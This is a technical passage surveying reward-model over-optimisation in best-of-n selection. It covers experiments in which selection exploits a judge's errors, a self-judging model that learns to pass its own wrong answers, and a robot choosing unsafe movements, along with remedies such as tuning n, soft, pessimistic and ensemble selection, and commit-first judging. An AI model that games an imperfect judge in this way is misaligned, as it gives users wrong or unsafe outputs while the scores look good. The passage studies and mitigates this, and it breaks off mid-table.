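Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but human comparisons were too expensive for them to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. It compared pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator and always labelled the one it scored higher as the better answer.

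The team trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They used best-of-n to select the answers with the highest proxy scores, and treated the gold model's score of each selected answer as its true quality. They normalised the gold scores to a variance of 1, with the generator's average at 0. As n grew, the average gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell.

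### A formula for the rise and fall

One formula fitted the gold scores under best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the average gold score of the selected answers, and KL is the divergence ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. Quality returns to the generator's own level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the peak.

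Gao and colleagues report α and β only in graphs, so the table uses invented round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 candidates.

| n | KL in nats | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
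| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the best result, and sampling seven times as many candidates as the peak requires lowers the result by only 5%. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Halving β doubles d at the peak and quadruples the divergence, which moves the peak from 147 candidates to 24 million. With a moderately more robust judge, there could therefore be no decline at any n that a developer could practically use.

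The team chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it on new data by running best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and report that it predicted the gold scores accurately. The formula can't hold at every n, because its R falls without limit as d grows, while best-of-n can never return anything worse than the generator's worst answer.

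Gao and colleagues rule out normally distributed noise as the only cause of the decline. They attribute it mainly to the extremal effect, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the judge's training data.

### Judge size, training data and generator size

Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. Larger judges had a lower β, so strong selection led to less over-optimisation.

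Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing would give ln 2, or 0.693. Larger judges did not cross the 2,000-comparison threshold much earlier than small ones. This result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it may be peculiar to their setup.

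They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion. The larger generator wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, although a more capable generator might be expected to expose the judge's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

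### What the synthetic standard leaves out

The formula describes averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. The paper shows the answers selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n increases, using a judge with 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
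| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which best-of-10 returned and best-of-30 did not. But the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's standard the last row is the best answer in the table. The experiment defines quality as the gold model's score, including any errors in that score. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They measured how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but in a real system the labels can also depart from what people want. They add that their proxy and gold models may share errors, which would hide some of the over-optimisation.

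The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, while human labellers often disagree. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 test of noisy labels by Dubois and colleagues. When 25% of the labels were noisy, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. In their own experiments, Jinnai and colleagues saw a decline beyond 32 candidates when the proxy had little training data.

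Real reward models can also differ more than this synthetic pair. Jinnai and colleagues used three public reward models as proxies, and these had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold-standard reward model.

### Self-play against an answer key

Checking answers against an answer key avoids relying on a fallible gold model. In a preprint, Zhou used an answer key to measure what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question in a set of school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the solutions. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected.

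After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. In a control run that trained with the answer key in place of the judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points. With Google's Gemma as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs.

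Zhou derives a limit on the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected ≤ 1 − accuracy

The limit follows from arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Experiments can only measure how close the gap comes to that limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
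|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| School mathematics, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

A judge can therefore mislead most when the generator is usually wrong. Zhou created this situation in the main experiment by suppressing the model's reasoning, so the 74-point gap is not typical of a model working normally.

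### Best-of-16 on programs

Self-play changes the generator, so those figures don't apply to best-of-n. Zhou also tested selection without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judged all 1,920 itself. Zhou measured true quality with unit tests that the judge never saw.

When the number of candidates increased from one to 16, the judge's pass rate for the selected program rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two measures grew from 20 points to 59. Selection left the programs' performance on the tests practically unchanged and did not make it worse.

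This design was unlikely to produce a peak in accuracy. The judge only accepts or rejects each program, and the system picks at random among the accepted ones. On any single problem, adding candidates can therefore only move accuracy in one direction, from the generator's own level towards that of the accepted programs. The average over problems could still rise and then fall.

The judge had some ability to pick out right programs, so the near-absence of any gain needs another explanation. In a separate audit on the same 120 problems, with one program for each, it accepted 88% of right programs and 45% of wrong ones. About 46% of the programs it accepted were right, compared with 30% of all programs. If it did so mostly by telling easy problems from hard ones, it would be little help in choosing among 16 programs for the same problem.

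The gap also depended on the judge and its instructions. It was 38 points at 16 candidates when the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same 1,920 programs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it was −11 points under strict instructions and +72 under lenient ones. In a smaller test on 30 competition mathematics problems, the gap was 35 points when a Mistral model judged its own answers, but about a third of those answers had no readable final result.

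### Robot actions and a simulator with known errors

Outcomes got worse with more candidates in some robot tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, a judge scored them for progress and safety, and the arm followed the highest-scoring one for five control steps before the system chose again. An episode could contain up to 40 such choices.

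The researchers planted errors in copies of the physics simulator and used these as judges instead of a learned model. One copy added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the others, the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An unaltered copy served as the perfect judge. This setup gives unusual control over the judge's errors, but a trained judge's errors may follow different patterns.

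On average over all 60 tasks, selection with an imperfect judge still helped.

| Judge | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The three imperfect judges averaged 47.0%, so they kept about half of a perfect judge's gain in safe completion. Position noise removed nearly all of that gain.

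The reversals appear in single tasks and small groups. The most striking is in a task where the robot hands over a can of soda. With position noise, completion fell from five of ten episodes with five candidates to one of ten with 75. If the true success rate were the same for both, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Khattar and colleagues chose which tasks and groups to display after seeing the results, and they say these illustrate patterns but do not independently confirm them.

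One of the group results held up in a larger sample. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the arm too strong in the judge's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. With 18 repetitions of each task instead of ten, it fell from 77% to 64%, while the rate with the perfect judge stayed above 80%. Even this is not a clear case of over-optimisation, because the judge's own score for the selected actions also fell. In a frying-pan task, the two scores moved in opposite directions, as expected. Between five candidates and 75, the average predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below it. But with the noisy judge, the robot almost never completed that task at any n.

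The most direct evidence of selection's effect is a count of unsafe actions in recorded situations. Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that chose the action with the best progress score among those the noisy judge predicted to be safe. The rule picked an action that actually violated a safety constraint 95 times when choosing from the first five candidates and 161 times when choosing from all 75. The situations were the same, so the increase came from searching more candidates, apart from a few cases in which the judge predicted none of the first five to be safe and the rule chose nothing.

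### Evidence of steady gains

In other experiments, researchers looked for a decline and found improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured the strongest gains, on open-ended medical and scientific questions: 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and n. The average quality of the candidates stayed about the same, so the gains came from the judges' choices.

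The gain also shows no sign of nearing a peak. If scores are normally distributed and a fixed share of each gain in score is real, the real gain should grow in proportion to the expected top score, which is 2.1 times as high for 40 candidates as for four. The measured gain grew by a factor of 2.2.

These figures are limited evidence because GPT-OSS-120B, not a person, graded the answers, using the same rubrics that the judges had used to choose them. An answer that met the rubric's wording without being useful could have scored well with both the judge and the grader. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is also a smaller model from the grader's family. The other judge, from the Qwen family, produced gains as well, so the shared family can't explain all of the gains. The study used small generators and 200 questions per subject, and it tested no more than 40 candidates.

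The same judges sometimes lowered scores when they chose among unfinished answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on the scientific questions without selection, but 40.5 when GPT-OSS-20B picked one of four continuations at each step. Sampling more candidates reversed part of this drop, and the score rose to 51.0 when the judge kept five of 20 continuations per step.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) searched more broadly, using right and wrong answers as the standard, and also found few declines, all of them in programming. It examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per question from each of four generators. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

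The same team drew 256 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of benchmark and reward model showed a statistically reliable decline. These curves end at 32 and 256 candidates, so they can't rule out a decline with more candidates. The selectors for terminal agents described earlier rarely picked actions that cheated, but they too chose from at most eight candidates.

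### What separates gains from declines

The cause of the one clear decline in those mathematics experiments is easier to locate because the Tulu reward model scored the same answers both with and without the questions. With the questions, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 64 candidates and did not reliably fall afterwards. Without them, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by six percentage points at 256.

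The difference was in the top-ranked answers. The 1% of answers that the judge scored highest were right 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer when the judge could see the question, but 3.1 points less often when it could not. Gui and colleagues prove that quality can decline as n grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, it falls as the score rises. Missing information was not enough to cause this fall. When the input kept a place for the question but masked its content, the top 1% were still better than average, and quality showed no decline beyond the margin of error. The unfamiliar form of the input may have misled the judge more than the lack of a question did.

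In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe selection on questions with right and wrong answers as a contest between the best-scored right answer and the best-scored wrong one. As n grows, accuracy improves at first if the judge ranks a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers get extremely high scores more often.

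| | Right answers have more extreme high scores | Wrong answers have more extreme high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks most pairs correctly | Steady gain | Gain, then decline |
| Judge ranks most pairs wrongly | Decline, then gain | Steady decline |

If the scores of both groups are normally distributed, a gain followed by a decline requires right answers to have the higher average score and wrong answers to have the more variable scores. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one:

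n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Here μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. In an invented example, half of the generator's answers are correct, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores average 0, and only their standard deviation differs between the rows below.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Pairs ranked correctly | n* | Part of the ranking where quality falls with score |
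|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 | Top 0.7% |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 | Top 5% |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 | Top 16% |

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish these three judges, yet n* ranges from 7 to 270,000. The formula is a rough guide because it ignores how often the generator is right, and accuracy can begin to fall long before n*. In the first row, the judge's scores are most reliable just below the top 0.7%, and best-of-n starts to select candidates scoring above that range when n reaches a few hundred.

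Gui and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, with a judge whose errors were largest on the worst answers. Selecting with such judges could give worse results than picking at random, and one of the judges that failed still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

These conditions fit the experiments reasonably well. The judges with steady gains were given the question in a familiar form, and the most successful also had a rubric, so their top-ranked answers were probably better than their average ones. The declines occurred with small reward models, noisy or scarce training labels, inputs in an unusual form, or a simulator with planted errors. The range of n also differed, since Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates and Zhang and colleagues stopped at 40. With at most 40 candidates, even a judge with a fault in the top 0.7% of its ranking would have shown a steady gain.

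## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by changing the judge or the rule that uses its scores to choose a candidate. Most of these remedies have a setting that must be tuned on answers whose true quality is known.

### Choosing n from held-out answers

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates. To find a suitable number, developers can set aside questions with an answer key that the judge never sees. In an invented example, the generator writes 64 answers to each of 300 such questions, the judge ranks them, and the developers mark them all against the key. They find that 40% of the answers in the bottom half of the judge's rankings are right, compared with 70% between the 50th and 95th percentiles and only 45% in the top 5%.

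The winner comes from the bottom half only if all n candidates do, which has probability 0.5^n. It comes from below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95^n. Therefore:

accuracy = 40% × 0.5^n + 70% × (0.95^n − 0.5^n) + 45% × (1 − 0.95^n)

| n | Accuracy of the returned answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 60.1% |
| 4 | 63.5% |
| 8 | 61.5% |
| 16 | 56.0% |
| 64 | 45.9% |

The developers should choose four candidates. The two-point difference between four and eight could be chance, since the test had only 300 questions, and sampling four takes half as much compute. The peak score is probably a little too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to have been raised by luck, so the developers should check their choice on new questions.

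Khalaf and colleagues automate this search with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes pairs of judge scores and true scores, converts each judge score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and finds the n at which a slight increase would leave average quality unchanged:

average over u of [true quality at u × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1)] = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 4 the dividing line is the 78th percentile, so a slightly larger n would make answers above it more common and answers below it rarer. HedgeTune solves for the n at which the resulting gains and losses in quality cancel. In the example this is 4.3, which HedgeTune rounds to 4.

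HedgeTune needs true scores for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but errors in those scores would shift the chosen n. Developers should also compute percentiles among answers to the same prompt, since scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Quality can peak more than once as n grows, so developers should plot the whole curve instead of relying on a single solution of the equation.

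### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n keeps a large pool but doesn't always return the top candidate. It draws one at random with probabilities given by a softmax of the scores:

probability of returning candidate i = e^(λ × score of i) / sum of e^(λ × score) over all n candidates

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the Moon example with λ at 1, the rule returns B 57% of the time, C 26%, A 13% and D 4%. Average true quality is 3.9, compared with 2 when the system always returns B. Random choice would give 4.5, so on a prompt where the judge ranks candidates this badly, soft selection does better than always returning B but worse than choosing at random.

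HedgeTune can also set λ for a fixed n. It weights the candidates in a pool by their chance of selection and looks for the λ at which a higher percentile no longer goes with higher quality on average. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the judge's scores equal to the true scores except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about 50 candidates upwards, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tried small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. Where quality fell as n grew, tuned soft selection kept it at its peak. Where higher judge scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which means the judge's scores had no effect on the selection.

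The 10% gain is relative to ordinary selection from a pool of the same size, but developers could reduce n instead. In the answer-key example above, soft selection on percentiles from a very large pool reaches at most 62.2%, which is far better than the 45% ordinary best-of-n would give with such a pool but slightly worse than best-of-4. Soft selection is more useful when the number of candidates is fixed for other reasons.

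Best-of-Poisson, another method from the same paper, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. If the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output distribution is very close to the exponential tilt, the ideal target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. At the same average score, its divergence from the generator is at most 0.007 higher than the tilt's. A developer can therefore approximate different strengths of training by changing μ, without training a new model each time. But true quality still falls if μ is too large.

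### Soft selection and reweighting in robot tests

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their simulated robot arm with 75 candidate movements. They divided the scores by a measure of how much scores usually varied among candidates for the same decision, then tested four values of the softness setting, β, which plays the same role as λ. The table shows the value they highlighted for each type of error in the judge's simulator.

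| Error in the judge's simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | β | Episodes with a violation, top score | Episodes with a violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 | 9.8% | 8.2% |

No single β was best on both measures for every type of error. The softest setting, β = 0.5, lost most of the benefit of selection when the simulator's value for the arm's strength was wrong.

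These gains are uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of four points is about one and a half standard errors. The researchers also compared several values of β on the same tasks. The two higher figures exceed the 49.8% that ordinary selection reached with a perfect simulator. Chance may explain this, or soft selection may also compensate for a weakness in the scoring rule, which looks only five control steps ahead.

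Changing how the score combines safety and progress was less reliable. Khattar and colleagues reweighted the two parts to maximise the selected movement's score in the accurate simulator. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the arm too strong in the judge's simulator, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 under soft selection. Across 57 held-out tasks with the same error, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm too weak, safe completion fell and violations rose. New weights can't fix the most dangerous mistakes, in which the judge predicts that an unsafe movement is safe.

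### Preferring answers that resemble the rest of the pool

Jinnai and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, regularised best-of-n, which adds a bonus for similarity to the other candidates:

adjusted score = judge's score + β × average similarity to the candidates in the pool

The researchers measured similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. At β = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, the judge's scores no longer affect the choice, and the method returns the most typical answer in the pool.

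With up to 128 candidates from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method beat ordinary best-of-n in most settings when scored by a stronger reward model. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending heavily on the judge and the dataset. One of the three judges did best at 20 on every dataset, but that was the largest value tested, so its best setting may be higher. Tuning β on about ten development examples was enough to beat ordinary best-of-n.

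The team also tried penalising answers that the generator gave a low probability, but in most cases this did no better than best-of-n. Probability depends heavily on wording. A penalty based on it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated texts, even though they mean the same thing and their embeddings are close.

The method usually has to compare every pair of candidates, which means 8,128 pairs for a pool of 128. With this measure of similarity, though, it can compute an answer's average similarity to the pool by comparing the answer's embedding with the average embedding. A more serious weakness is that typical answers aren't always good. If one candidate in 50 solves a hard problem and the rest make similar mistakes, the bonus favors the wrong answers.

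### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues limit how much more likely selection can make each answer. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for this distribution:

new probability of y = generator's probability of y × max(0, (score of y − t) / β)

The threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer scoring below t never appears. Above t, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in an exponential tilt. If the generator wrote only the four Moon answers, each equally often, then with β at 1 the threshold would be −0.2. The system would return B 52.5% of the time, C 32.5%, A 15% and D never.

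The algorithm has two stages:

1. It draws N candidates, scores them, and sets t so that the average multiplier is 1.
2. It draws new candidates one at a time and accepts each one that scores above t with probability (score − t) / (R − t), where R is the highest possible score. It returns the first one it accepts, or one more draw if it rejects N in a row.

This target maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the multiplier and 1. Squaring penalises large multipliers heavily. Raising an answer's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence but 0.5 of chi-squared divergence. Rare answers with greatly inflated scores are therefore much less likely to dominate the output.

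For a fixed β and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a better system is at most a constant times:

√C × ε + β × C + ε² / β

Here ε is the judge's typical error and C describes how well the generator covers the better system's answers. N doesn't appear in the bound, so drawing more candidates can't push quality below the guaranteed level. The best β is about ε/√C, which limits the shortfall to roughly √C × ε, the lowest limit that any method of this kind can guarantee. If ε is 0.05, C is 100 and scores run from 0 to 1, the best β is about 0.005 and the method needs at least a few hundred candidates. Developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β on held-out answers.

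On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. The guarantee protects against decline, but the pessimistic method may not peak higher than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative in practice and often fails to beat best-of-n when n is set to its best value. They object that the method treats all departures from the generator's usual output alike, even though the judge is more likely to be wrong about some than others. Their alternative lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the judge. Block co-wrote both papers.

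The method trains a second, small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The training set consists of ordinary answers from the generator and needs no quality labels. The network's predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = judge's score − λ × (prediction error)²

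The system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Yu and colleagues tested this method with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and a public reward model as the judge. They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions, so the other two tests, one on harder mathematics and one on varied reasoning, measure how well it transfers.

| Test | Judge alone, at its best n | Judge alone, n = 512 | Judge and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
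|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 9.6 points at 512 candidates, but only 1.8 points over the judge alone at its best n. On both harder tests, the judge with the penalty did worse than the judge alone with a well-chosen n. The penalty alone worked better on those tests, which suggests that the judge's scores hurt selection more than they helped.

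One pair of answers helps explain the gain on GSM8K. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution in the wrong format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th, and a short, correct solution in the requested format rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from selecting answers in the expected format, which would matter less on tasks without one.

The second network has to reproduce the reward model's features well, but larger versions that did so more accurately led to less accurate selection, because they also learned to reproduce its features for unusual answers. Training the second network to reproduce a random network's features instead worked much worse. With 512 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same test.

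Penalising unfamiliar answers can favour wrong ones. If the generator often makes a particular mistake, answers containing it look familiar and avoid the penalty, while a correct but original solution may be penalised.

### Combining several judges

The remaining remedies change the judge. One is to score each answer with several reward models, known as an ensemble, so that a flaw in one model is not enough to give an answer a high score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a constant times the variance.

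In an invented example, five judges give an exploit scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all of them give a sound answer 0.8. Averaging returns the exploit because its mean is higher, at 1.0. Ranking by the lowest score returns the sound answer, because the exploit's lowest score is 0. A large enough penalty on variance also returns the sound answer, because the exploit's scores have a variance of 4 and the sound answer's have none.

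Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model provided the labels and measured true quality. With up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final result by up to about 30% over the average single judge, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented any visible decline, but the mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Single judges had already lost quality with this many candidates, so these improvements don't indicate what an ensemble would add with 16 candidates. Five judges also take five times as many scoring calls as one.

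### Why judges with a shared blind spot don't correct each other

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they differ between judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If each pair of judges has correlation ρ, an ensemble of J judges is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models in their tests were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.8.

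Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates B, the polished wrong answer about the Moon, by 1.5 points, their scores are the same as if B really were 1.5 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that without outside evidence or further assumptions, no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance doesn't help, because the judges agree.

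Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, using 32 candidates per question from a very small generator. On 120 test questions, averaging five judges' scores raised the share of correct selected answers by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the five other rules they tried for combining scores, including the minimum and a variance penalty, was reliably better than the average. The averaged judges picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, compared with 36.7% for perfect selection. The test is too small to rule out modest differences between the rules, and selecting from 32 candidates applies much less selection pressure than selecting from 12,500, as Coste and colleagues did.

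Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. After the generator had trained on its own verdicts, this panel still accepted 55% of the generator's wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Shared errors explain only part of the 55%, because the judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers in that run. The panel would have accepted 47% even if the judges' errors had been independent. Shared errors mattered more on programs, where each judge was stricter. Three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as independent errors would produce.

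Training the generator against the three-judge panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou found a much larger improvement by changing what a single judge does before its verdict. When Qwen3-4B only scored the proposed answer, it accepted about 90% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution independently and reject the proposed answer if uncertain lowered this only to 71.9%. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the proposed answer in all three cases. The test covered 128 questions, and the wrong answers came from a generator already trained to satisfy this judge. A Llama judge improved similarly,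 accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers.

If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of wrong acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. A rate of 71.9% is far above this limit, so the candidate must have influenced the supposedly independent calculation. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well as making it commit first. On all 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

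The method fails when the judge can't solve the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 test on programming problems, committing first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate from 38 points to 23 for an eight-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. A smaller gap means the judge overestimates the pass rate by less, but not necessarily that it selects better programs.

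The results on school mathematics also come from a favorable case, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, got only about 20% right. A system with such a judge could skip selection and return the judge's own answer. The method requires answers that software can compare exactly. For open-ended questions, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

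### Checking against a standard the judge never sees

The standard used for tuning must be independent of the judge, like the answer key in Zhou's experiments. A second reward model is less reliable because it may share the judge's mistakes.

A standard can also be noisy. Afrin and Shihab show that if developers estimate errors by subtracting a noisy standard from the judges' scores, they can't tell the noise from an error that all the judges share. If the judges' average error has a variance of 0.5 and the standard's error has a variance of 0.3, the estimated variance will be 0.8. With two standards whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, developers can estimate the judges' average error against each standard and take the covariance of the two estimates, which is 0.5 on average.

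Finding two such standards is difficult when there is no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as standards. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of model could reverse a conclusion about which answers were better. They also derived a statistical guarantee that limits how much selection can reduce answer quality. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

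Once developers have chosen n, they should also test the system at that value. For each fresh question, they can compare the selected answer with one picked at random from the same pool. With 300 questions, they would check at most 600 answers, compared with 19,200 to draw the whole curve in the earlier example, so human experts could do the checking.

They should repeat the test whenever they increase n, because an exploit too rare to matter with four candidates can reach far more users with 1,000.

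## Whether the judge is the author of the selected answer

In the Moon example, the generator wrote every word of B, but the user reads B rather than A because of the judge's scores. Either model could be called the effective author, meaning the one whose preferences best explain the output. "Preference" here means only the order in which a model's scores or probabilities rank the answers, so a model can have one without wanting anything.

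Three criteria help compare the claims: how much information each part contributes, how much the output changes when somebody replaces that part, and whose purposes the choice serves. The same answer can have a different author depending on which criterion is used.

### How much information the judge supplies

A judge that picks one of 16 candidates supplies at most 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one item in 16. Specifying a 400-token answer without any help takes far more, about 6,800 bits, because each token takes about 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3. The generator supplies most of these bits, because at each point it gives most of its probability to a few tokens. If 1 bit per token remains on average (an assumed figure), the generator's probabilities account for 6,400 bits and leave 400 undetermined.

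| Source | Bits of a 400-token answer |
|---|---|
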